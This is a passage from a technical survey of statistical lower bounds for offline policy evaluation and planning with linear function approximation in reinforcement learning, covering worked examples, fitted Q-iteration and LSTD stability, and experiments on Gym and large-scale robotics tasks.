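Brantley and Kakade also bound how much one step can multiply the error in general. Regression controls the average squared error over the data, but the next target depends on the error at whatever state comes next. With the best possible coverage and features of length at most 1, the largest error is at most $\sqrt d$ times the root-mean-square error, so a step can multiply the error by up to $\sqrt d$. The coin-flip instance multiplies it by $\sqrt{d/2}$ at every step.

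### How much distribution shift LSPE tolerates

The formula also leads to a positive result. Let $\Lambda_h$ be the feature covariance of the data at step $h$. Let $\bar\Lambda_h$ be the covariance of the features that the targets use there, meaning the next states of the records from step $h-1$ combined with $\pi$'s actions. At step 1, it comes from the start state alone. The low-distribution-shift condition is

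$$\bar\Lambda_h \preceq C_h\,\Lambda_h, \qquad C_h \ge 1,$$

which means that in every direction of feature space, the mean square of the features LSPE looks up is at most $C_h$ times that of the features it has data on. If only the Q-function of $\pi$ itself is linear, and the ridge penalty is of the right size, Wang, Foster and Kakade prove that with high probability

$$\big(\hat V_1(s_1) - V_1(s_1)\big)^2 \;\le\; c\,\Big(\prod_{h=1}^{H} C_h\Big)\, dH^5\sqrt{\frac{d\log(dH/\delta)}{N}}.$$

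The proof bounds the matrix product one factor at a time. Projecting the targets onto the features never increases their length, and evaluating the result at the next states multiplies its squared length by at most $C_h$ plus a sampling error. The ridge penalty keeps that error below $1/H$ per step, so it contributes at most a factor of $e$ over the whole horizon.

The product is what matters for long problems. Over 50 steps with the same $C_h$ at each step, it behaves like this:

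| $C_h$ | Product over 50 steps | Factor on the error itself | Extra records at the usual $1/N$ rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.7 times |
| 1.1 | 117 | 10.8 | 117 times |
| 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 34 million | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ times |

The theorem as stated is weaker than the last column, because its bound on the squared error falls only as $1/\sqrt N$. The number of records therefore grows with the square of the product, a factor of about 14,000 for $C_h = 1.1$. Wang, Foster and Kakade remark that further conditions on the data would improve the rate. Even at the slower rate, a mismatch of 10% per step is manageable over 50 steps, but a factor of 2 per step requires an impractical number of records. For the product to stay bounded at any horizon, $C_h - 1$ has to shrink like $1/H$.

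If $\pi$ itself collected the data, $C_h = 1$. Feature coverage guarantees only $C_h \le d$, even when the smallest eigenvalue is $1/d$, the largest possible. On the coin-flip instance with 8 features, for a policy that stays whenever it is in an ordinary state, $C_1 = 8$ and every later $C_h$ is 4. The product is $8 \times 4^{19}$, about $2.2 \times 10^{12}$, and dividing it by $N$ gives exactly the variance behind the table of errors above. The product can therefore be tight, but it is often pessimistic because each $C_h$ describes the worst direction at its own step, and those directions need not line up as they do here.

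### No bias, but an enormous variance

Without the ridge penalty, LSPE is unbiased as long as the covariance matrices are invertible. This is because the noise at each step averages to zero, the datasets for different steps are independent, and every operation is linear in the targets. On the coin-flip instance, the average estimate over many fresh datasets is therefore the correct value, 0 in world 0 and 1 in world 1. But the estimate from a single dataset with a million records per step is typically off by more than a thousand. Clipping it to the interval from 0 to 1 would give a result close to a coin toss between 0 and 1.

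Importance sampling is also unbiased with exponential variance, but its variance comes from mismatched actions, whatever the features are, rather than from mismatched features as in LSPE. In the earlier case of random choices between two actions, a fraction $2^{-H}$ of the episodes match the target policy's actions at every step and have weight $2^H$. The rest have weight 0, so the mean squared weight is $2^H$. If every matching episode earns 1, the estimate from $n$ episodes has variance $(2^H-1)/n$. The base of the exponential is smaller when the data policy is more similar to the target. For example, if the data policy picks the target's action 90% of the time, the mean squared weight is $(1/0.9)^H$, which is 194 at 50 steps.

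Fresh data from the target policy avoid both problems. Suppose the learner can start an episode at a state-action pair, follow $\pi$ to the end and add up the rewards. The total is an unbiased sample of $Q^\pi_h(s,a)$ and does not depend on the learner's estimates. Regressing these totals on the features is the one-step problem again, with noise variance at most $H^2$, so the squared error is of order $H^2 d/n$. Least-squares policy iteration, which Lagoudakis and Parr proposed in 2003, can alternate between evaluating a policy this way and improving it. All-policy realizability keeps each new policy's Q-function linear, and Wang, Foster and Kakade note that polynomially many samples are then enough. But each new policy needs new episodes, so none of this is possible with a fixed dataset.

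### Experiments with pre-trained features

In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested whether errors multiply this way outside a construction built for the purpose. They used discounted problems, where the counterpart of LSPE is fitted Q-iteration (FQI). FQI repeats the regression on a single dataset, each time using the previous round's estimate in the targets. Jiang and Xie describe its policy-evaluation version as the prototype of temporal-difference methods, a family that includes many deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Since the data never change, the same matrix $\gamma L$ acts in every round, and the error after $T$ rounds depends on its powers up to $(\gamma L)^T$. The low-shift condition becomes $C < 1/\gamma^2$, so for $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must be below about 1.02.

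The first experiment was a simulation with 100 random features, $\gamma = 0.99$, 100 or 200 records, and noiseless rewards chosen so that the value function is exactly linear. Over 100 rounds, the error of FQI grew exponentially, more slowly with 200 records than with 100, and it closely followed the size of the matrix powers. The failure comes from FQI itself, because without noise, 100 records give 100 linear equations in 100 unknowns, and solving them directly gives the right parameter.

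The main experiments used six standard control tasks from the OpenAI Gym benchmark, from balancing a pole on a cart to making simulated robots walk. For each task, the researchers trained a policy online with a deep reinforcement learning method. They used the final policy as the target policy to evaluate and the last hidden layer of its value network as the features, so realizability should hold at least approximately. Each dataset combined one million samples from the target policy with either up to two million samples from random behaviour or one million from one of four weaker policies. They repeated the process five times and measured the root-mean-square error over 100 states.

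One of the two methods they ran was least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which solves directly for the parameter at which FQI would stop changing. Its errors on two robot tasks were:

| Dataset | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy only | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| + 0.5 million random samples | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| + 1 million random samples | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| + 2 million random samples | 16.9 | 67.8 |
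| *Average true value* | *321* | *337* |

Adding data made the estimates worse, even though the original million samples were kept. A plausible reason is that a random record often ends in a state that the target policy rarely visits. The regression then needs a value for the target policy's action in that state, and may have little data on it. The increase is large in relative terms, but an error of 5% on Hopper or 20% on Walker2d is far smaller than the thousandfold errors of the coin-flip instance.

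FQI did much worse with data from the weaker policies. Across the six tasks and four weaker policies, its error was larger than the gap in value between the target and the weaker policy in 19 of 24 cases, so the estimate could not reliably tell which policy was better. That test is harsh where the gap is small, and on Hopper two of the "weaker" policies scored slightly higher than the target. The size of the errors is better evidence, since nine exceeded 1,000, including four on tasks where the average value was between 90 and 337. FQI passed all four comparisons on HalfCheetah. The errors did not consistently grow as the added policy got worse. On Walker2d they were 121, over 1,000, 43 and over 1,000, going from the best added policy to the worst.

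The setup favoured the methods in two ways. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by comparing the estimates with the true values, which is impossible with offline data alone, and the choice mattered a great deal when the data included random behaviour. At least 30% of each dataset also came from the target policy, so importance sampling with the correct weights would have had low variance. However, the features represent the value function only approximately, and the experiments cannot separate the effect of that approximation from the amplification of noise.

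### Tests at larger scale

Four years later, in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether much more data would help. They generated datasets of up to one billion transitions, a thousand times the usual size, for each of four difficult simulated robotics tasks. None of four standard offline methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving many cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but were not enough.

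To isolate the cause, they built a "combination lock" with $H$ states in a row and two actions. The right action moves the learner one state forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and the data cover all states and actions evenly. They compared ordinary one-step deep Q-learning with a version whose targets add up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. Both methods aim to learn the same optimal Q-function, but the 64-step version needs 64 times fewer updates to carry value estimates back along the row. For $H$ from 256 to 4,096, the one-step version had much larger errors relative to the true Q-function, even though both versions fitted their own targets about equally well. Its errors grew with distance from the end of the row, and changing the network size or learning rate did little to reduce them. Multi-step targets also improved results substantially in many cases on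 the robotics tasks.

This is good evidence that errors build up over long horizons in practice, but it does not test the exponential theorem. The theorem concerns noise in exactly linear problems, while the lock has full coverage and could be solved with a table. Errors in the values also do not explain every failure on the robotics tasks, since one of the four standard methods only imitates the recorded behaviour and learns no values. Park and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to learning the policy, and their best method shortens the horizon for both the values and the policy. It was the only method with non-trivial results on all four tasks, but it did not master them.

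Shortening the horizon also has a drawback. Multi-step targets include rewards from the policy that collected the data, so using them requires assuming that short recorded segments are close to optimal. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from fixed-length segments can make optimal and suboptimal policies indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic MDPs with unlimited data.

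### Which problems linear estimators can solve

The Gym results varied so much between tasks that a single number for the distribution shift seems too crude. Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation*, found the exact conditions for discounted problems in which the target policy's Q-function is linear. Write $\Sigma_{\text{cov}}$ for the covariance of the data features and $\Sigma_{\text{cr}} = \mathbb{E}[\phi(s,a)\,\phi(s',a')^\top]$ for the cross-covariance with the next features, where $a'$ is the target policy's action. With unlimited data, each round of FQI multiplies the parameter error by

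$$A = \gamma\,\Sigma_{\text{cov}}^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{cr}}.$$

FQI works if every eigenvalue of $A$ has absolute value below 1, a condition known as stability. If some eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, the variance of FQI grows exponentially with the number of rounds, even when it is given the exact transitions, because it still has to estimate the rewards. LSTD only needs $I - A$ to be invertible, which is a weaker condition, because it solves $(I - A)\theta = \Sigma_{\text{cov}}^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi r]$ directly. When $I - A$ is not invertible, no method that relies only on these averages can succeed, even with infinite data, because another reward function produces the same averages but a different Q-function.

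Their two-state example shows the difference. State $s_0$ leads to $s_1$, which leads to itself. The single feature is 1 in $s_0$ and 2 in $s_1$, and the rewards are fair coin flips, so the true parameter is 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 90% of the data from $s_0$,

$$A = 0.9 \times \frac{0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4} \approx 1.52.$$

FQI multiplies any error by 1.52 per round, so after 50 rounds the error is more than a billion times larger. LSTD divides the average of feature times reward by $1.3 - 1.98 = -0.68$, and its estimate goes to 0 as the amount of data grows. The paper states that $I - A$ is invertible here for every mix of data, but there is one exception. When a third of the data come from $s_0$, $A$ is exactly 1 and LSTD fails too. A table with one entry per state would still give the right values.

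The earlier conditions turn out to be special cases:

| Condition | Requirement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low distribution shift | $C < 1/\gamma^2$ | stability, so FQI and LSTD work |
| Bellman completeness | updates of linear functions stay linear | stability, so FQI and LSTD work |
| Contractivity (Kolter, 2011) | a matrix inequality that makes $A$ shorten every vector | stability, so FQI and LSTD work |
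| Symmetric stability (Mou and colleagues, 2020) | the symmetric part of $A$ has all eigenvalues below 1 | $I - A$ invertible, so LSTD works |

In the last two rows, $A$ is written in coordinates that make the data covariance the identity. Perdomo and colleagues show that none of the four conditions is necessary. To see why low shift is not, suppose that all the data come from a state with feature 1, which leads with equal probability to states with features 3 and −3, after which the reward stops. The next features are three times as long as the data features, so $C = 9$. But their average is 0, so $A = 0$ and an error in the parameter cancels out in the targets. $C$ measures only how long the next features are, while $A$ also accounts for how they relate to the current ones.

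Stability determines whether FQI eventually finds the answer, but the number of records it needs depends on how large the powers of $A$ become before they shrink. If each step of an $H$-step problem has its own block of features, the matrix moves errors back exactly one step at a time, so $A^H = 0$ and the problem is always stable. This includes the coin-flip instance, but with 8 features and 20 steps, the earlier powers of its matrix multiply a squared error by up to $4^{19}$, about 270 billion. The sample bound of Perdomo and colleagues depends on this growth through a matrix $P$, the sum of $(A^k)^\top A^k$ over all $k$ in the same coordinates. $P$ can be small even when the effective horizon is very long. For example, if a state with feature 1 repeats with probability 0.7 and otherwise leads to a state with feature 0, then $P$ is at most 2 for every discount factor $\gamma$.

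They also show that if the features represent the Q-function only to within $\epsilon$ everywhere, the methods' extra error is proportional to $\epsilon$, with a factor that becomes large when $I - A$ is close to singular. That fits the uneven Gym results, although nobody computed $A$ for those tasks.

Reweighting the data can change $A$ itself. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) weights the regression towards the states and actions that the target policy visits. With accurate weights, each round shrinks the error by a constant factor, so the accumulated error stays bounded even without completeness. The method has to estimate the weights from the same offline data, and errors in them enter the bound.

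## Would unlimited data, or the best possible choice of data, be enough?

The coin-flip instance is hard because its coin is noisy. With unlimited flips, a learner would find the bias, and with it the value of every policy. It needs trillions of records, which is impractical but finite. In discounted problems, even an infinite dataset can leave the value undetermined. This can happen even when someone who knows the whole class of problems chooses which state-action pairs to record.

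### A two-state problem that no amount of data solves

The simplest example appeared within weeks of the theorem. Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020), in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*, use two states and one action, so there is only one policy to evaluate. State $s_A$ leads to $s_B$ with a reward of 0. State $s_B$ returns to itself with an unknown reward $r$ between 0 and 1 at each step. The single feature is $\gamma$ in $s_A$ and 1 in $s_B$. All the data come from $s_A$, so every record shows a reward of 0 and a move to $s_B$.

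Realizability holds, because $s_B$ is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$ and $s_A$ is worth $\gamma$ times that, which makes the value exactly linear with parameter $\theta = r/(1-\gamma)$. Feature coverage holds too. The covariance of the data is $\gamma^2$, or 0.81 for $\gamma = 0.9$, against a maximum of 1. But the data give the learner only one equation for $\theta$, the Bellman equation at $s_A$:

$$\gamma\,\theta = 0 + \gamma\,(1\cdot\theta).$$

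Every number $\theta$ satisfies it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, these three worlds produce identical datasets:

| Reward in $s_B$ | Parameter $\theta$ | Value of $s_A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 |

The safest estimate for $s_A$ is 4.5, which can be off by 4.5 no matter how many more records we collect. FQI fits $\gamma\theta_{\text{new}}$ to the target $\gamma\theta_{\text{old}}$, so every round returns the number it started with. Here the matrix $A$ of Perdomo and colleagues is the number $\gamma\cdot\gamma/\gamma^2 = 1$, so $I - A$ is zero and LSTD has to divide zero by zero. A single record from $s_B$ would determine the value of $s_A$.

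The example extends to $d$ features by making $d$ separate copies, which gives a covariance of $(\gamma^2/d)\,I$. It also extends to finding a good policy. Suppose $s_A$ has a second action leading to a third state, which loops with its own unknown reward, and each action has its own coordinate. Only $s_A$ offers a choice, so the Q-function is the same for every policy and all-policy realizability holds. If one loop has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, the wrong action has a value 9 lower at $\gamma = 0.9$, and the data don't show which action is wrong.

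*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) connects this failure to a gradual one. It studies LSTD when only the target policy's Q-function is linear. The analysis replaces the true dynamics with the best linear prediction of the next feature vector from the current one, then checks how well the data cover the features that this linear model would visit. In the two-state example, the only recorded move goes from feature $\gamma$ to feature 1, so the linear model multiplies the feature by $1/\gamma$ at every step, although the real feature stays at 1. Discounting by $\gamma$ exactly cancels this growth, so the discounted sum of predicted features is infinite.

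Their coverage parameter is

$$C = (1-\gamma)^2\,\phi_0^\top M^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\text{cov}}\,M^{-\top}\phi_0, \qquad M = \Sigma_{\text{cov}} - \gamma\,\Sigma_{\text{cr}},$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average feature vector at the start. With $n$ records, the error of LSTD is of order $\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C\log(1/\delta)/n}$ once $n$ is large enough, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the records in the two-state example come from $s_B$ and that episodes start in $s_A$. Then $M = p(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $C$ is about 2.9 when half the records come from $s_B$, 67 when a tenth do and 6,600 when a hundredth do. It becomes infinite when none do.

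### Between impossible and exponential

A smallest covariance eigenvalue of $\gamma^2/d$ is slightly below the best possible value, $1/d$ (2% below at $\gamma = 0.99$). In *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021) constructed a family of instances that covers the range between these two values, provided that $d\gamma^2 > 1$. Their chain is a discounted version of the coin-flip instance in which each ordinary state has a twin that leads to it and has a feature vector $\gamma$ times as long. If all the data come from the twins, the smallest eigenvalue is $\gamma^2/d$, and no amount of data helps because the data contain no coin flips. The eigenvalue rises to $1/d$ if all the data come from the ordinary states, and the number of samples needed is then finite but exponential in $d$.

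The exponent contains $d$ instead of the horizon because a discounted problem uses the same parameter vector at every time step. Each level of the chain needs its own $m$ coordinates, so $d$ features allow only $d/m$ levels. With 40 features, $m = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the chain has 20 levels. Telling a value of 0 from a value of 1 then takes on the order of 7 billion coin flips, and only one record in 20 is a flip.

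### The best data anyone could choose in advance

The hard instances so far depend on a poor choice of data. They are small enough for a table, and data spread over every state-action pair would solve them. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an offline learner can do with the best data for its class of problems. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. It proves lower bounds for the following protocol, in which an "oracle" plays the part of an ideal data collector:

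1. The oracle receives a class of MDPs and a budget of $n$ queries. It knows every MDP in the class and the algorithm that will use the data, but not which MDP is the real one.
2. It chooses all the queries at once. It may either list state-action pairs or name deterministic policies for the learner to follow for a given number of steps.
3. The learner receives the exact reward and the exact transition probabilities at every queried pair. This is equivalent to infinitely many samples of each.
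4. The learner outputs a policy or, if the task is evaluation, receives the target policy only now and estimates its Q-values at the start.

If no oracle can make the learner succeed, no data distribution fixed in advance can either. The budget $n$ counts distinct pairs, so a lower bound on $n$ means that fewer pairs are not enough, even with infinitely many samples from each.

Most problems are easy under these generous rules. One query per state-action pair solves any tabular problem, and $d$ queries solve a one-step linear problem. An $H$-step problem with linear values takes $dH$ queries, because exact feedback lets us solve backwards from the last step without error. This also solves the coin-flip instance, since the exact reward at the last step equals the coin's bias. The method doesn't work for a discounted problem, which has no last step to start from.

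Amortila and colleagues asked whether the discounted and finite-horizon lower bounds are "essentially the same". Under exact feedback they are not, because cutting off a discounted problem after enough steps destroys exact linearity, even though it changes the values very little. At the last step of a shortened two-state example, $s_A$ is worth 0 and $s_B$ is worth $r$, and no multiple of the features $\gamma$ and 1 gives those two values. New features for each step could restore linearity, but they would have to give $s_A$ the feature 0 at the last step, and data from $s_A$ would then cover nothing.

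### How the next state cancels a feature

Zanette's hard problems have infinitely many states or actions, with feature vectors that fill the unit ball. In a two-dimensional version, the start state offers every vector $a$ in the unit disc as an action, with feature vector $a$. Every later state is a vector in the disc, and its only action has that vector as its feature. A hidden unit vector $w$ and a hidden sign determine the MDP, and the value of $a$ is $a^\top w$ or $-a^\top w$ depending on the sign. Since only the start state offers a choice, every policy has the same linear Q-function.

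Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose that the oracle queries $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their covariance is exactly $I/2$, the best possible. Both rewards are 0, and the next state is $(a^\top w/\gamma)\,w$:

| Query $\phi$ | Next feature vector $\phi^+$ | $\phi - 0.9\,\phi^+$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $(0.40, 0.53)$ | $(0.64, -0.48)$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | $(0.53, 0.71)$ | $(-0.48, 0.36)$ |

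Each query gives the equation $(\phi - \gamma\phi^+)^\top\theta = 0$, so the learner measures $\theta$ along the vector in the last column. Both vectors are multiples of $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $w$. The parameters $w$ and $-w$ therefore fit the data equally well, and the action $(1,0)$ could be worth 0.6 or −0.6. In the family of Chen and colleagues, a covariance of exactly $I/d$ turns an impossible problem into an exponentially hard one, but this example shows that it does not always do so.

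The cancellation requires a next feature vector of length $|a^\top w|/\gamma$, but features have length at most 1. If $|a^\top w|$ is at least $\gamma$, the MDP instead gives a reward of $\pm(1-\gamma)\,a^\top w$ and moves to state $a$. These actions form two small caps of the ball, one around $w$ and one around $-w$, and the reward depends on the hidden sign only in these caps.

The oracle does not know $w$, so it has to place queries that reach a cap wherever the caps may be. In two dimensions with $\gamma = 0.9$, four queries 45 degrees apart are enough, since $w$ or $-w$ is always within 22.5 degrees of one of them and $\cos 22.5°$ is about 0.92. In many dimensions, a cap is a minute fraction of the ball. By comparing volumes, Zanette shows that for $d \ge 5$ the number of queries must be at least

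$$\gamma\sqrt d\,\Big(\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}\Big)^{(d-1)/2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 2.5 million for 8 features and $4 \times 10^{17}$ for 21. It is exponential in $d$, but for fixed $d$ it grows only polynomially with the effective horizon, unlike the $(d/2)^H$ of the coin-flip instance. Classical optimal experimental design picks the feature vectors that best determine a linear regression. It uses at most $d(d+1)/2$ distinct vectors, or 231 for 21 features, and repeating those queries forever does not help.

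### Data from policies, and a learner that can react

The version above assumes that the oracle can query only individual pairs. If it could follow a policy, it would succeed quickly. After the action $(1,0)$, the later states all lie along $w$, with lengths 0.67, 0.74, 0.82 and 0.91, each $1/0.9$ times the one before. The last state is inside a cap, and its reward reveals the sign.

Zanette therefore uses different instances, with weaker realizability assumptions, when the data come from running policies. For policy evaluation, all the MDPs share the same known transitions, and $w$ is hidden in the target policy, which the learner receives only after data collection ends. Only that policy's Q-function has to be linear.

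For policy finding, only $Q^*$ has to be linear. The start state has an exit worth 1/2, like the one in the reduction of Wang and colleagues. Its other actions are the vectors $a$ in the unit ball with no negative entries. Such an action leads with probability $\min(a^\top w/\gamma, 1)$ to an intermediate state where the same vectors are available, and otherwise ends the episode. In one world the action also gives a reward of $\max(a^\top w - \gamma, 0)$, and in the other it gives no reward.

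In the world where playing $w$ earns reward, the best plan is to play $w$ forever, which is worth 1. An action outside the cap around $w$ is worth $0 + \gamma\,(a^\top w/\gamma) = a^\top w$, and one inside is worth $(a^\top w - \gamma) + \gamma = a^\top w$. $Q^*$ is therefore linear. In the other world, these actions are all worth 0. A learner with no query inside the cap cannot tell whether to exit, and the wrong choice loses 1/2 in value. Restricting the actions to nonnegative vectors weakens the bound, because all possible caps lie in a $2^{-d}$ fraction of the ball. The denominator $2(1-\gamma)$ becomes $2^{3.5}(1-\gamma)$ in the paper's appendix (the main text gives a slightly larger bound that the derivation does not support). At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 21$, the learner still needs about 13 billion queries.

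A learner that can react to what it sees needs only 22 queries, or $d+1$ in general. It first plays the action $\gamma e_i$ for each of the 21 coordinates. Each play reaches the intermediate state with probability exactly $w_i$, so the learner then knows $w$. Next it plays $w$ and receives either $1-\gamma$ or nothing, which identifies the world. Zanette proves this exponential separation between offline and online learning. The count assumes that each query returns exact transition probabilities. With sampled transitions, the learner could estimate each $w_i$ from frequencies, and polynomially many plays would be enough, because the final action only has to land well inside the cap.

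### Noise, missing information and missing feedback

The three lower bounds have different causes and different remedies.

| | Wang and colleagues | Amortila and colleagues | Zanette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | $H$ steps | discounted | discounted |
| Data | fixed, coverage $1/d$ | fixed, coverage $\gamma^2/d$ | any choice made in advance |
| Records per pair | limited | unlimited | unlimited |
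| Linear Q-functions | every policy | every policy | every policy for single-pair queries, otherwise the target policy or $Q^*$ |
| Requirement | about $(d/2)^H$ records | no number is enough | distinct pairs exponential in $d$ |
| Cause | noise in a coin | no record of the decisive reward | unknown location of the decisive reward |
| Remedy | more records | one record from $s_B$ | feedback between queries |

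Each of these stronger results is weaker in other respects. Amortila and colleagues show that even infinitely many samples can be insufficient, using only two states, but their result gives up the fixed horizon and has slightly weaker coverage. Zanette's bound holds for every data distribution, but it needs many state-action pairs, since one query per pair solves any small table. It also drops the all-policy realizability assumption when the data come from policies. In both discounted results, the decisive states are missing from the data, so concentrability fails, as it does in the coin-flip instance.

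### How much feedback does the learner need?

Zanette's instances need only two rounds, with $d$ queries to locate the cap and one to probe it. Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no fixed number of rounds is always enough. In their instances, the next states cancel a whole subspace of directions instead of a single direction. After a first round of polynomially many queries, a subspace of dimension about $d^{1/4}$ can remain undetermined. The learner can then concentrate its queries on that subspace, but after the second round a subspace of dimension about $d^{1/16}$ can remain undetermined.

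The number of rounds must therefore grow at least like $\log\log d$, for $\gamma$ above about 0.87 and large enough $d$. This growth is very slow. For $d = 65{,}536$, the formulas give 16 undetermined dimensions after one round and 2 after two. Johnson and colleagues show that a learner with exact feedback after every query can evaluate a policy exactly with $d$ queries if the features fill the unit ball.

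The paper leaves open whether $\log\log d$ is the true requirement. The same construction would give $\log d$ if someone found a better way to pack subspaces. The bounds do not apply when the action set is finite. For a learner that collects its data by following policies, the paper proves the bound only for policy evaluation and leaves open whether finding a good policy is equally hard.

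## Does a simulator that can be queried anywhere remove the difficulty?

A planner with a simulator can solve every hard instance described so far, because it can query the decisive states directly and choose each query based on earlier results. If the Q-function of every policy is linear, least-squares policy iteration finds a good policy with polynomially many queries.

That last guarantee requires much more than realizability of $Q^*$. In October 2020, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that it is not enough for $Q^*$ to be linear in the known features, even though a planner only has to find a good policy.

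### The planning task and the theorem

The setting is called local planning. The planner receives the current state and may query the simulator at any state and action, choosing each query based on all earlier answers. When it stops querying, it returns one action for the current state. The environment carries out that action, and the planner starts again in the new state. The planner is given the feature vector of every state-action pair in advance and has unlimited computing time, so the only resource that counts is the number of queries.

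A planner is $\delta$-sound if, for every MDP in which $Q^*$ is linear in the given features, the actions it returns over an episode earn an expected total within $\delta$ of the optimum. The theorem says that for a small enough constant $\delta$, every $\delta$-sound planner needs

$$\min\big(e^{\Omega(d)},\ \Omega(2^H)\big)$$

expected queries on at least one such MDP. In discounted problems, the bound is $e^{\Omega(d)}$. A planner whose queries grow only polynomially in $d$ and $H$ must therefore fail somewhere. Since a simulator can reproduce online episodes with $H$ queries each, the same conclusion holds for a learner that can only play episodes from the start.

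The hard MDPs have deterministic transitions and rewards between 0 and 1, but the number of actions is exponential in $d$. It is tempting to blame the theorem on that. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, point out that this cannot be the whole explanation, because estimating a linear function from examples takes polynomially many of them however many inputs there are. In a one-step problem, a planner could query a well-chosen set of actions, fit $\theta$ by regression and pick the action with the highest prediction, even among billions. (They also prove an exponential bound with far fewer actions, using a different construction.)

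The regression fails over several steps because the planner cannot sample $Q^*$ directly. A query at the first step returns one reward and one next state. To turn that into a sample of $Q^*$, the planner would have to act optimally from the next state onwards, which is what it is trying to learn.

### The earlier bound for approximately linear values

The question had been open since at least 2019, when *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues) proved an exponential lower bound for values that are only approximately linear. It lists exactly linear $Q^*$ as an open problem for online episodes, for simulators, and even for learners that know all the transitions.

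The instance is a binary tree with $H$ levels, where each of two actions leads to a different new state. One of the $2^{H-1}$ final states has a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. Without helpful features, a learner can only try final states one by one, which takes on the order of $2^H$ attempts. The theorem shows that features that predict the values of all policies fairly well do not help.

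The features come from a fact about high-dimensional space. In $d$ dimensions at most $d$ vectors can be exactly at right angles to each other, but exponentially many can be nearly so. RL Theory's *Limits of query-efficient planning* states this as a version of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. For any $\tau > 0$ and any $k \ge d$ with

$$d \ge \frac{8\ln k}{\tau^2},$$

there are $k$ vectors of length 1 whose inner products with one another are all between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The proof simply draws the vectors at random. The chance that a given pair violates the bound is at most $1/k^2$, and there are fewer than $k^2/2$ pairs, so a random draw succeeds with probability at least 1/2.

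Each state at a level of the tree now gets its own vector. Under any policy, only the state on the path to the reward can have a nonzero value at each level. If that value is $v$, setting $\theta$ to $v$ times the state's vector makes the prediction exact at that state and off by at most $\tau$ everywhere else. For a tree with 30 levels, about 16,000 features are enough to predict the values of all 537 million final states to within 0.1, but a learner still has to search the tree for the reward.

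In the precise statement, with an error of $\delta$ of order at least $\sqrt{H/d}$, any algorithm needs

$$\Omega\big(\min\{|\mathcal S|,\ 2^H,\ e^{d\delta^2/16}\}\big)$$

episodes to come within 1/2 of the optimum with probability 0.9, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. This holds even if the learner knows the transitions, so the obstacle is not exploration in the usual sense. Since random vectors work, Du and colleagues conclude that almost every feature map of this kind makes the tree hard.

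The approximation error therefore has a threshold. RL Theory considers policy iteration with a simulator when every policy's values are linear to within $\varepsilon$. It finds a policy that is within about $2(1+\sqrt d)\,\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the best. To guarantee a loss $\delta$ well below $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$, however, a planner needs on the order of

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{32}\Big(\frac{\sqrt d\,\varepsilon}{\delta}\Big)^2\Big)$$

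queries. With 10,000 features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, guaranteeing a loss of 1/30 takes on the order of $10^{12}$ queries, although 1/30 is more than three times the error of the features.

These bounds disappear when the values are exactly linear, since the exponent is zero at $\varepsilon = 0$. The tree instance also stops working, because the learner receives the features before it knows which of the $k$ final states has the reward, so the features have to represent all $k$ possibilities. Each possibility is a function that equals 1 at one state and 0 at the rest. These functions are linearly independent, so representing them exactly takes $k$ features, as many as a table would. Using fewer features would introduce the small errors that hide the reward, and exact linearity rules those out. Each exact value that the learner observes at a new feature direction also removes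 one dimension of uncertainty about $\theta$. If transitions and rewards are deterministic, a 2013 result of Wen and Van Roy gives a polynomial algorithm for linear $Q^*$. A hard instance with exact linearity therefore needs noise, and it must keep the learner from observing any informative value.

### The hidden action and the tree

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári combined the nearly orthogonal vectors with a different kind of tree. The version below follows RL Theory's *Planning under $q^*$ realizability*, which uses inner products of at most 1/4.

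There are $k$ actions, and each action $a$ has its own vector $u_a$ of length 1 in $d-1$ dimensions. The inner product of two different vectors is between −1/4 and 1/4. One action, $a^*$, is secretly the best one in every state. A state is the sequence of actions taken so far, so the state $(a,b)$ means that the episode began with $a$ and then $b$. The rules are:

- The action $a^*$ pays a reward immediately and ends the game. From then on, the episode stays in game-over states that pay nothing.
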